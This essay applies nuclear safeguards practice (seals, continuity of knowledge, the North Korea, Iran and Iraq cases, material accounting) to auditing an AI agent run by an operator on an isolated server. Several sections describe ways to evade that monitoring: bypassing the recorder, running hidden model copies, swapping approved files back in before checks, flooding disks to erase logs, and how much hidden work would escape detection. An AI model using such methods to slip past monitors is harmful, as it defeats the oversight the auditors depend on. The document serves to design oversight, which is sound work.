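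Suppose the operator supplies ten identical recorders, and the auditor picks two at random to install and sends the other eight to a laboratory. For both installed recorders to be compromised and every recorder in the laboratory to be clean, the operator must tamper with exactly two, and the chance that the auditor picks that pair is 1 in 45.

Those odds apply only if the laboratory can recognise the tampering. If every chip from the factory has the same undetectable flaw, testing more of them won't help. Random removal therefore works best against swapped parts and altered software, while using devices from separate suppliers offers some protection against a flaw in a whole production run. The auditor of the isolated server should use both methods, and keep each recorder simple enough for the laboratory to examine properly.

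### Sealing the isolated server

The auditor wouldn't need to seal everything in the room, but would give priority to the path from the agent to each recorder and any route around it.

| Item | Protection | Check at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| Core of each recorder | Enclosure with wire foil, intrusion switches, key erasure and backup battery | Surface, opening log, and a fresh random number signed with the recorder's key |
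| Recorder disks | Signatures on the data, plus a passive seal on the cover | Signatures, and the seal's pattern against its reference photographs |
| Cables linking the model, harness and gateway | Tamper-indicating conduit | Whole length, including joints |
| Cases of the model server and harness computer | Cabinet with an electronic optical seal | All walls, the opening log against the repair log, and the processors' identity numbers |
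| Unused ports | Blocking plugs with passive seals | Each plug and its pattern |

The random-number test shows that the recorder still has its key, but a device with a copy of the key would also pass, so the auditor has to examine the enclosure as well. It would also make sense to replace one recorder with a spare at randomly chosen visits and send the old one to the laboratory.

Most openings will probably be for repairs. If the seal log shows that someone opened the server cabinet for 20 minutes on day 33, and the repair log lists a new fan at that time, the auditor can inspect the fan and look for added cables or devices. An opening with no matching repair needs an explanation, even if every signature on the 1.8 million actions is valid.

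## Keeping continuity of knowledge, and losing it

An auditor who finds an unexplained opening in the seal log has to decide how much of the earlier evidence they can still rely on, even if the signatures verify and the model file looks untouched. Nuclear inspectors face the same decision whenever a camera fails or somebody cuts a seal. In both North Korea and Iran, they have lost information they could not recover.

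### Attaining knowledge before maintaining it

The IAEA's glossary uses the phrase "continuity of knowledge" to explain what seals and cameras are for, but has no entry for it. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* (Bean, Blair and Pickett, 2014) quotes a fuller definition, in which continuity is the outcome of an "uninterrupted and authentic" system of data about an item or activity, which lets the IAEA conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use.

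Inspectors therefore have to gain the knowledge, usually by measuring something, before they can maintain it. The IAEA does sometimes seal unmeasured material to "freeze" it until an inspector can measure it. Before that measurement, the seal shows only that the contents have not changed.

Some power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, but inspectors check the plant's inventory every year. According to the IAEA, inspectors don't verify the fuel inside a closed core at the yearly check. To maintain their knowledge of the fuel between measurements, they rely on the seal that has been in place since the previous check, and they examine the fuel itself the next time the operator opens the core.

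The IAEA's practice of pairing devices matters most where inspectors can't verify the material again. The extreme case is spent fuel in a deep underground repository, because nobody can measure it after the repository closes. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting reliance on continuity of knowledge as unprecedented. It recommends several independent measures at every access point and suggests that transport casks may need two independent seals. An AI agent's past actions are like buried fuel in that an auditor can't go back and measure them.

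Two recorders add much less protection if they tend to fail together. Let $p$ be the chance that a recorder loses some data during one interval, and $\beta$ the share of those losses that have a cause common to both recorders, such as a flood or the same software bug. The chance that both lose data in the same interval is roughly:

$$P_{both} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If each recorder loses data in one interval out of 20 and the causes are all separate, both lose data in about one interval in 400. If a fifth of each recorder's losses come from causes that affect both, the rate rises to about one in 86. The two recorders on the isolated server have separate disks and power supplies, but they would still share a room, and possibly a software update.

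They also overlap only partly, since the recorder at the model boundary can't see what a script does after the agent starts it.

Status messages, which the IAEA calls state-of-health data, are of little use if the auditor can't read them until the next visit. On an isolated server, a recorder that fails at a random moment would go unnoticed for 45 days on average. An inexpensive remedy would be to have the recorder display an eight-digit code each morning, computed from the date, its own condition and a secret key that it shares with the auditor. The operator's staff would read the code to the auditor over the telephone. They couldn't fake a healthy code without the key, and the auditor would learn of a failed recorder within a day. A strict site might still refuse to release a code that it can't interpret.

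### How often to visit

The IAEA bases its deadlines for detection on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its glossary gives these estimates:

| Starting material | Time to make metal weapon components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, including mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
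| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within about one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for irradiated fuel, and a year for other nuclear material.

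The same reasoning gives a simple condition for AI. If $V$ is the number of days between visits, $R$ the days the auditor needs to review the record, and $H$ the days from the start of the misuse until the harm is past repair, then timely detection requires:

$$V + R \le H$$

With visits every 90 days and ten days of review, the auditor can be sure of catching misuse in time only if the misuse takes at least 100 days to cause harm. The average delay before detection would be 55 days if misuse began at a random time, but an operator that knows the schedule can begin the day after a visit.

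Some misuse of an agent is slow enough for periodic visits to catch in time. An operator might retrain the model step by step to remove its restrictions, or have it gradually build files on thousands of people. But copying the case files to a USB drive takes minutes, and no practical schedule of visits could catch that in time. The record can only deter such fast acts, so anything that must not happen even once needs a control that prevents it on the spot, such as a gateway that blocks the transfer.

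The IAEA separates abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. A protracted leak from the isolated server might be one short document a day for 90 days. No single transfer would look remarkable, so the auditor has to check the total for the whole interval as well as look for single large transfers.

Random visits make the schedule harder to exploit, and the IAEA carries out some inspections at random and at short notice. If visits were purely random and averaged 90 days apart, an operator that began misuse right after one would face a 10% chance of another within ten days, compared with zero under a fixed 90-day schedule. But about one gap in seven would last longer than 180 days, so it seems better to keep the 90-day visits and add an occasional surprise one.

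Bean and colleagues argue that there is an optimum rate of checking. They point out that nearly continuous checks produce enormous amounts of data that may not increase inspectors' confidence, and they compare the problem to digital sound, where equipment samples a continuous signal at separate moments. This is a reason to run cheap automatic checks on the isolated server every hour and expensive human ones every few weeks. The automatic checks have to be frequent enough that an operator can't swap something out and put it back between checks.

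### What inspectors do after a gap

Like other anomalies, a broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing. According to the IAEA, measuring the material ultimately settles the matter. The agency's examples of compromised measures include seals that staff broke by accident or in an emergency. A state normally has to report such a break by the fastest means available.

Inspectors have three options after a gap. They can measure again, and the IAEA has a type of inspection that can re-establish an inventory partway through an accounting period. They can try to reconstruct what happened from other records, such as shipping documents, operating logs and data from instruments that kept working. If neither is possible, they have to report that they can't reach a conclusion.

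Measuring again works for a stock, meaning something that is still there to count, but generally not for a flow, such as the number of parts a workshop made last spring. If a seal breaks on a container with 8 kg of plutonium and the inspector finds all 8 kg inside, the gap in knowledge did little damage. The inspector can count the workshop's parts afterwards only if they are all still in one place, and has to rely on the workshop's owner to say where that is.

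### The starting state of an AI system

For an AI system, the stock is a set of files, and the auditor attains knowledge of it by hashing them at the first visit. The set should include:

- the model's weights
- the harness, along with its libraries, tools and settings
- the standing instructions that the agent receives at the start of each run
- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow

The instructions are easy to overlook because they may be only a page long, but one added sentence can change an agent's behavior as much as new weights would. The auditor should also hash the files in the assigned folder to check later whether they have changed.

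The auditor should read the disks with a separate device, because the operator's computer could display the expected hashes regardless of what the disks contain. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 GB, which a device that reads 500 MB per second can hash in about five minutes.

Re-measuring a model file is easier than re-measuring nuclear material, where every measurement has some error. After a gap, the auditor can hash the file again, and a match means the file is identical to the original. But, as with attestation, the match applies only to the moment of the check, and the operator may have just swapped the approved model back in. Nuclear inspectors know a similar trick, in which a state borrows material from another site to cover a shortage during their visit.

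The agent's behavior happens over time, so if nobody recorded what it did on a certain afternoon, nothing remains to measure. Rerunning the model could show what it would probably have done with a given input, but not which input it received.

### Updates, repairs, power cuts and full disks

Most gaps will have dull causes, and the parties can plan for them.

| Break | What the auditor can restore | What may stay unknown | Precaution |
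|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Identity of the old and new files | Which version took which actions | Record both hashes at the changeover and keep the old files |
| Repair | Condition of the hardware, seals and files | Anything the server did with its case open | Stop the agent first and record the shutdown |
| Power cut | Length of the gap, if the recorder's clock kept running | Actions taken while only the recorder was off | Give the recorders longer backup power than the server |
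| Full disk | Everything up to the moment it filled | Everything after that | Stop the agent, and never overwrite old entries |

An agency that retrains its model every week would produce 13 versions between visits. At 140 GB each, keeping them all would take about 1.8 TB, a modest amount of storage. Without the old versions, an auditor who finds a suspicious action from day 20 could not examine the model that took it.

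An operator may fill a recorder's disk deliberately. The two recorders need about 73 GB per interval, so a 1 TB disk should last more than three years. But a program that sent junk data through the gateway at 100 MB per second could fill the remaining space in under three hours. If the recorder deleted its oldest entries to make room, the operator could use the junk data to erase evidence.

Suppose the gateway's recorder was passive and missed six hours, or about 5,000 actions, because of the power cut on day 41. An auditor could still reconstruct part of the missing record. The model-boundary recorder may still hold the agent's side of the exchange, and hashes of the folder from before and after the gap show the net changes to its files. The hashes don't show whether the agent read or copied a file, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged.

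Much then depends on the other ways data could have left the machine. In six hours, a USB port running at 100 MB per second could carry more than 2 TB. If the plug in that port is still sealed, the auditor can rule out that route and check the next. Even if the folder claim stays undecidable for those hours, the auditor could report that the folder's contents had not changed and that the unused ports had stayed shut, which is much more useful than reporting nothing.

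### North Korea in 1994, 2002 and 2009

North Korea is the clearest case of a state destroying evidence without removing the material. Its small reactor at Yongbyon held about 8,000 fuel rods. Inspectors wanted to know whether these were the original rods from 1986 or whether North Korea had replaced them and extracted plutonium from the first load. The question had been open since 1992, when the agency's measurements did not match North Korea's declaration.

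A fuel rod's composition changes the longer it stays in a reactor, at a rate that depends on its position. Inspectors could have measured rods from known positions to work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor. But in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor and refused to let inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. In early June, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it could no longer establish with confidence whether North Korea had diverted fuel from the reactor in the past.

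Inspectors could still count the rods in the storage pond, but North Korea had destroyed the link between each rod and its position in the reactor, so they couldn't reconstruct the reactor's history. An AI operator could do something similar by merging several logs into one file and dropping the fields that show which run each entry came from. The text would survive, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct the sequence of events.

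Later that year North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and related plants. The IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and inspectors on site. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left at the end of the month. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement to shut the plants down. In April 2009 North Korea ended its cooperation again. This time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves before they left.

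North Korea acted openly in both years, so the equipment did not have to withstand tampering for long, and the agency knew at once that it was no longer gaining new information. Tamper-indicating hardware works against a host that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement. If the host no longer minds being seen to break the agreement, a seal can only show when the break happened. The earlier work still had some value, because outsiders knew roughly how much fuel had been under seal in 2002 and could estimate how much plutonium it contained.

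### Iran from 2021 to 2022

Iran's case is more instructive for AI because the cameras kept recording for over a year while inspectors could not see the pictures. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran had accepted monitoring beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement, including cameras at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran then passed a law requiring it to stop the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021.

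Two days before that date, Iran and the agency reached a temporary technical understanding that let the agency continue necessary monitoring for up to three months (IAEA, 2021). In their joint statement, reproduced on Iran Watch, Iran also promised to keep applying its ordinary safeguards agreement in full.

Iran would keep the recordings while the cameras continued to run. According to The Iran Primer, Iran promised to hand the recordings over if the United States lifted its sanctions. Otherwise, Iran's atomic energy organisation said, the footage "will be deleted forever". IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021) reported that the organisation's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran would also take the cameras down.

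The sanctions stayed, but Iran did not carry out the threat that spring. On May 24, 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed to store the data for another month, until June 24, according to a further IAEA report (2021). In practice, the arrangement lasted much longer. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that Iran continued to let inspectors service the equipment every three months, while the data stayed under seal inside the country.

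In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment, and data was lost. Iran blamed sabotage. It allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

Because of that loss, the IAEA concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts, going back to February 23, 2021. A national total needs a figure from every workshop for every month, so one missing figure leaves the total unknown even if all the other footage is perfect. The agency could still use the remaining data to check whether Iran's eventual declarations were consistent with everything it knew. Claims about an AI agent have the same weakness. A gap in the record on day 41 doesn't affect a claim about day 12, but it undermines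 any claim about how many times the agent did something over the full 90 days.

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the equipment that went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement: 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. About 40 other cameras stayed in place. The same day, 30 of the 35 members of the IAEA's board voted for a motion critical of Iran, according to the newspaper Dawn. The next day, inspectors took down the cameras at three locations and stored them there with their data, under IAEA seals.

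The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the stored data stayed sealed and the equipment went back within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter measures. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the removal came "very, very close" to ending any chance of reconstruction.

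Iran did not restore the equipment in that time. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, key centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that continuity.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Until mid-2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect the next day, but the inspection never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13 and that the United States joined the 12-day campaign.

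By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in that campaign. In a confidential report of November 13, the agency said that it did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The IAEA cannot restore continuity of knowledge there because it never established it.

The agency also can't verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. In principle, inspectors could recover this knowledge by measuring whatever is there, if Iran let them in. But if some were missing, they would have to work out whether it was under rubble, spilled or somewhere else, and each month without access makes that harder. Another war broke out on February 28, 2026 and damaged nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily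 News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

Iran explained its refusal by telling the agency that talks on inspections can't proceed while the US president publicly threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran says it is firmly committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allow. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

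Western governments reject this account. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

A state may be secretive because it fears its inspection data will guide the next air strike or because it is hiding uranium, and the IAEA is equally ignorant in both cases. An auditor should likewise keep the verdict on a claim separate from any judgment of blame. If an operator has a good excuse for a gap, the auditor can clear the operator of blame but shouldn't change the verdict from "undecidable" to "supported".

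### Who should hold the stored data

Under the 2021 arrangement, seals protected the recordings from secret changes, but Iran controlled whether the IAEA would ever see them, so the data became something to bargain with. An AI operator that keeps the only copy of a behavioral record would have the same power.

A checkpoint would expose any change to the 73 GB on the isolated server, but the operator could still refuse to hand the data over. To prevent that, a full copy has to leave the operator's control at each visit. The copy fits on a pocket-sized disk.

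An operator with classified prompts will object, so the copy would have to be encrypted, and the operator would want some control over the key. But if the operator alone held the key, it could withhold the data as effectively as Iran did. The key would need to be split so that the operator couldn't block its use alone, or held by somebody both sides accept. Where even an encrypted copy can't leave the building, the auditor should read what the agreement allows during every visit so that unread data doesn't pile up. A breakdown would then lose at most the data from one interval between visits, whereas Iran's arrangement put more than a year of recordings at risk.

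The case of the 1994 fuel rods also suggests that an operator should make no irreversible change until the auditor's equipment has confirmed that it has the necessary data. The IAEA describes such a system for nuclear plants. Software compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards instruments and notifies the operator when the two match. The operator waits for this notice before taking a step such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel.

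On the isolated server, the irreversible steps would include deleting an old model version, wiping a disk or replacing the harness. The recorder could check that it had the old hash, the new hash and a complete log up to that minute, and then show a green light. The check would take seconds, so the operator would have little reason to skip it, and an unconfirmed deletion would be harder to explain as an oversight.

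### What a missing record should mean

Treating every gap as a violation would punish honest operators for storms and failed disks, but if auditors ignored gaps, a guilty operator would interrupt the monitoring to hide a violation. The 99.7% coverage in the day 41 example is reassuring if the gap was random, since a violation at an unrelated time would have had only a 0.3% chance of falling within the gap, but it offers little reassurance if the operator could choose the six hours.

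Some invented numbers help to show how suspicion should grow. Say that 2% of operators are hiding something and always create a gap to do it, while honest operators have one by accident in one interval out of five. The odds that an operator is guilty after a gap are:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.10$$

This is a probability of guilt of about 9%, so most operators with a gap would be honest. After gaps in three consecutive intervals, the last factor becomes $1/0.2^3 = 125$, and the probability rises to about 72%.

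The calculation for three gaps assumes that an honest operator's accidents are unrelated, but they often share a cause. A bad generator or a badly designed recorder would cause a gap in every interval, and the auditor, who supplied the recorder, may be at fault. So before drawing conclusions from repeated gaps, the auditor should replace the recorder and have someone check the power supply. If the gaps continue, or always coincide with a certain kind of work, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

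Outside evidence, such as a power company's outage report for day 41 or a similar gap in a neighbouring building's recordings, would also support the operator's story. An operator that reported the outage the same day deserves more credit than one that could have reported it but waited for the auditor to find it.

An honest operator should be able to bear the consequences of an unexplained gap. The auditor could hash all the files again, replace the seals, and visit every 30 days for a while, so that at most 600,000 actions would accumulate between visits instead of 1.8 million. This would cause an honest operator some inconvenience, but it would deny a guilty one much of the freedom that the gap was supposed to provide.

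### If the operator refuses a visit

If a recorder could hold only the data from one interval between visits, a late visit would leave a gap in the record. The two recorders on the isolated server would produce about 300 GB in a year, so there is no good reason to install less storage than that. Batteries and sealed parts should also last through several missed visits. A visit delayed by illness, bad weather or a security alert would then leave the record intact, although the auditor would detect any misuse later.

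The agreement should also say what happens as the delay grows, because this will be much harder to settle during a dispute. The IAEA's limit of three to four weeks in 2022 is a useful precedent, but the agency announced it only after Iran had begun removing the cameras. For the isolated server, the gateway could be built to stop passing tool calls 120 days after the auditor's last visit, using the clock inside its sealed core. This would give the operator a 30-day grace period, during which the agent could take another 600,000 recorded actions.

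A determined operator could break open the gateway or run the model on another machine, and with no auditor on site, nobody would see the broken seal. North Korea did much the same openly. The automatic stop is still useful because an operator could no longer let inspections lapse by repeatedly postponing them, and would have to commit a deliberate and visible breach to continue. But it can't replace a penalty outside the machine, such as losing the licence or access to future models.

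A military operator will probably reject the automatic stop, especially if the operation that needs the system has also made the visit impossible. The fallback could be a longer grace period and a duty to keep the sealed recorders safe until someone can collect them. If the recorders are intact when the operator lets the auditor in, the auditor can still audit the whole period, however long the wait. If they are gone, the auditor can establish a new starting state within a day, but the actions since the last visit will remain unverified.

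## Detecting activity the recorder never sees

Even if both recorders on the isolated server work perfectly for 90 days, the operator could be running a second copy of the agent on a machine the auditor doesn't know about. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where they regularly checked the declared reactors while a weapons program grew in other buildings.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had declared several facilities at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that inspectors went there twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the inspected ones, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the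 Agreement(s)*. The safeguards agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

The IAEA could have requested a special inspection elsewhere. But according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, the agency had never requested one anywhere, and there is no record of a treaty member asking for one in Iraq. Both men took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

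Iraq's nuclear weapons program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It relied mainly on huge electromagnets to separate the uranium isotope that bombs need. The largest plant, at Tarmiya, had eight separators running when the Gulf War began and room for 70. At full output, it could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Outside experts had overlooked this method, which the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Any research laboratory could buy the parts.

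Iraq also cheated inside a declared facility. At its Soviet-built reactor, it put nuclear fuel into a bundle meant only for display and secretly produced about 3 grams of plutonium.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and required Iraq to declare its weapons programs. Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991, still left out Tarmiya, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). When the first team visited in May, Iraq said the site made transformers, but inspectors noticed it had far more electrical capacity than such a factory would need. During their visit, a defector fled Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic project he said he had worked on as an electrical engineer. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be the magnets.

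Iraq had at least six hours' warning of each early attempt to inspect the equipment, and each time it hid the equipment or refused entry. On June 28, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound. Guards kept them out of the main area but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy. On July 7, Iraq declared its enrichment programs, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

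### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adds it to its safeguards agreement must report on all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle, including work that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter every building on the site of a declared facility, so the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha would no longer be off limits. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of nuclear material.

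The agency can ask to see any location. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the minimum notice as 24 hours for undeclared locations and two hours for some inspections at declared facilities. Iraq had hidden its magnets with six hours' warning, a quarter of the notice required for undeclared locations. Sampling partly makes up for the time a state has to hide evidence, because traces of uranium are hard to clean away.

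*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but there have been at most a few known attempts to cheat, and undiscovered programs wouldn't be counted. Wider access also takes years to produce firm conclusions. In June 2026 the EU noted that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 states that have the protocol in force.

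### North Korea in 1992

Inspectors discovered a false declaration by analyzing material that North Korea itself had given them. In May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The inspectors sampled this plutonium and the waste left from the separation.

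Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching compositions, but North Korea's samples did not. Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match", in a statement published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The results also suggested several reprocessing campaigns, but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

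More waste samples might have answered that question, and waste is hard to hide because there is so much of it. Blix estimated about 200 cubic metres for each kilogram of plutonium. The agency suspected that waste was stored at two sites. At one, officials had seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other, pictures showed that somebody had covered the site with earth and planted trees.

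North Korea said that both sites were military and refused access. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea also objected to the agency's use of information from another party. In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. In June North Korea suspended its decision to leave the treaty.

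Inspectors in Iraq missed Tarmiya because they monitored only declared sites, and better cameras at the declared reactors would not have revealed it. In North Korea, the undeclared work left physical traces in material that inspectors were allowed to sample, and the country apparently did not realise how much those traces would reveal. But the samples proved only that the declaration was wrong. To find out how much plutonium was missing, the agency still needed access that North Korea could refuse.

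### Two ways around an AI recorder

An operator could run a second copy of the model elsewhere. It could also bypass the recorder on the monitored server, much as Iraq used a declared reactor for undeclared work. For example, it might log in to the model's machine directly, feed the model prompts from a disk and save the answers there. Nothing would then cross the cable where the recorder sits.

A second copy doesn't affect the folder rule, which concerns only the monitored server. But a claim such as "the operator never used the model to write malware" also depends on what the operator does on every other computer they can reach, so an auditor could at best report finding no evidence against it.

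Auditors of AI systems can look for a weak counterpart to the mismatched samples. If a document apparently written by the agent turns up elsewhere but isn't in the record, the auditor has reason to suspect a second copy of the agent or a bypassed recorder. Unlike plutonium, which contains evidence of its history, the text could have been written by a person or a different model.

### Why a material balance fails for software

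Inspectors can also detect missing nuclear material with arithmetic. The IAEA calculates what it calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\mathrm{MUF} = (PB + X) - (Y + PE)$$

$PB$ is the stock at the start of a period, $X$ is everything that came in, $Y$ is everything that went out, and $PE$ is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 507 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

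For whole items such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. Plants that process powders and liquids rarely get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a waste store. At a plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Large plants therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounts.

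Nuclear material accounting depends on the fact that removing a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves a kilogram less there. But copying a 140 GB model takes only minutes and doesn't change the original's size or hash, so a balance of model files would come out at zero even if the operator had made fifty secret copies.

Running a copy takes processors, memory and electricity, and an auditor can try to account for those instead. The auditor can count processors exactly, like fuel assemblies, but any measurement of processor time, like one of plutonium in a pipe, has an error, and some use could go undetected within it.

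### Methods with a track record in arms control

A hardware inventory would show whether the declared processors are still where the operator said they were. Inspectors have long counted nuclear items this way, but doing the same for AI chips is still a proposal. Baker considers it for treaties on training large models with thousands of specialized chips. By his rough estimate, inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less.

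An inventory is much less useful for detecting a second copy of a small model. Two large data-centre processors have enough memory to run the 140 GB model. The model takes up only 35 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, and can then run on a well-equipped desktop computer. An inspectorate is unlikely to count every such computer in a country.

Searching the site could reveal undeclared servers, extra cables and hidden disks. Iraq's experience suggests that searches should be unannounced. Iraq managed to move magnets weighing more than 50 tons, and a server is light enough for two people to carry. A server also leaves no trace comparable to uranium dust after it is removed. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. This would make it harder to add or remove equipment,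 but only at the monitored site.

Electricity use can expose a large secret facility. The substation at Tarmiya could supply 175 megawatts, and a hidden data centre with tens of thousands of processors would need tens of megawatts. But a single server uses only a few kilowatts, about as much as some electric heaters, so its electricity use is unlikely to reveal it.

Whistleblowers can report on places that no instrument covers. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors also depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. The Iraqi case shows how unreliable whistleblowers are as a source, because the program employed about 27,000 people and the crucial defector came forward only after the war. Two people could run a second copy of an agent, which leaves very few potential informants. Giving the operator's staff a protected way to contact the auditor would still be worthwhile, since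 any of them might know about a hidden machine. Tips can be mistaken or malicious, so a tip should lead to an inspection before anyone reaches a verdict.

### Proposals for controlling copies and memory

One of Cankaya's defences against hidden work is memory wiping, in which a trusted device would overwrite all of a server's working memory and then reload only the approved software. This would remove a second model that existed only in memory. The memory challenges described earlier could show that the server had no room for one at the time of the check. Neither method covers other machines, and an operator could reload a hidden model from a disk as soon as the wipe or check was over.

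Another proposal is to encrypt the weights with a key that stays inside the monitored device. The operator could still copy the file, but the copies would be useless without the key. This comes closest to making a model behave like an object that can be in only one place. Processors with protected modes already provide much of what this requires, but physical attacks like those Sakurai describes might extract the key.

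If the operator extracted the weights even once, it could make any number of working copies, and resealing the device would not remove those copies. Encryption is also pointless for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An agency that retrains its own model would have the new weights in readable form unless the training also happened inside the protected device. Encryption therefore makes most sense for a closed model that the operator runs but doesn't modify.

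### How much work could hide on the isolated server

Resource accounting, another of Cankaya's proposed defences, compares the recorded work with the work the hardware did. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, and a real auditor would have to measure the true values.

Suppose that each action's 20 kB of text is about 5,000 tokens, of which the model reads 4,800 and writes 200. The server keeps its earlier work on old messages, so it doesn't process them again. If it reads 9,600 tokens per second and writes 100, each action takes:

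$$\frac{4{,}800}{9{,}600} + \frac{200}{100} = 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The 20,000 logged actions then account for 50,000 seconds of processor time a day, or 58% of the 86,400 available. The other 36,400 seconds would allow 14,560 unlogged actions a day, or about 1.3 million in 90 days. Comparing the log with the machine's capacity therefore rules out very little, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for tools.

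To narrow the gap, the auditor needs an independent measurement of how long the processors were busy, which a sealed power meter could provide. If the server draws 2 kW when idle and 6 kW when busy, it should use about 104 kWh a day doing only the logged work. A meter that reads 1% too low would miss about 1 kWh of that, enough to hide 15 minutes of extra work, or roughly 370 actions.

The table shows how many ordinary-sized actions could go undetected at different error rates in measuring busy time. The first two error rates are those for uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, but an AI auditor might not be able to match them.

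| Error in busy time | Unexplained time per day | Hidden actions per day | Hidden actions in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 seconds | 40 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 500 seconds | 200 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 seconds | 1,000 | 90,000 |

Even at 5%, the balance would reveal a second agent that did as much work as the first. It could not show whether the folder rule was followed, even at 0.2%, because copying a case file takes only one action.

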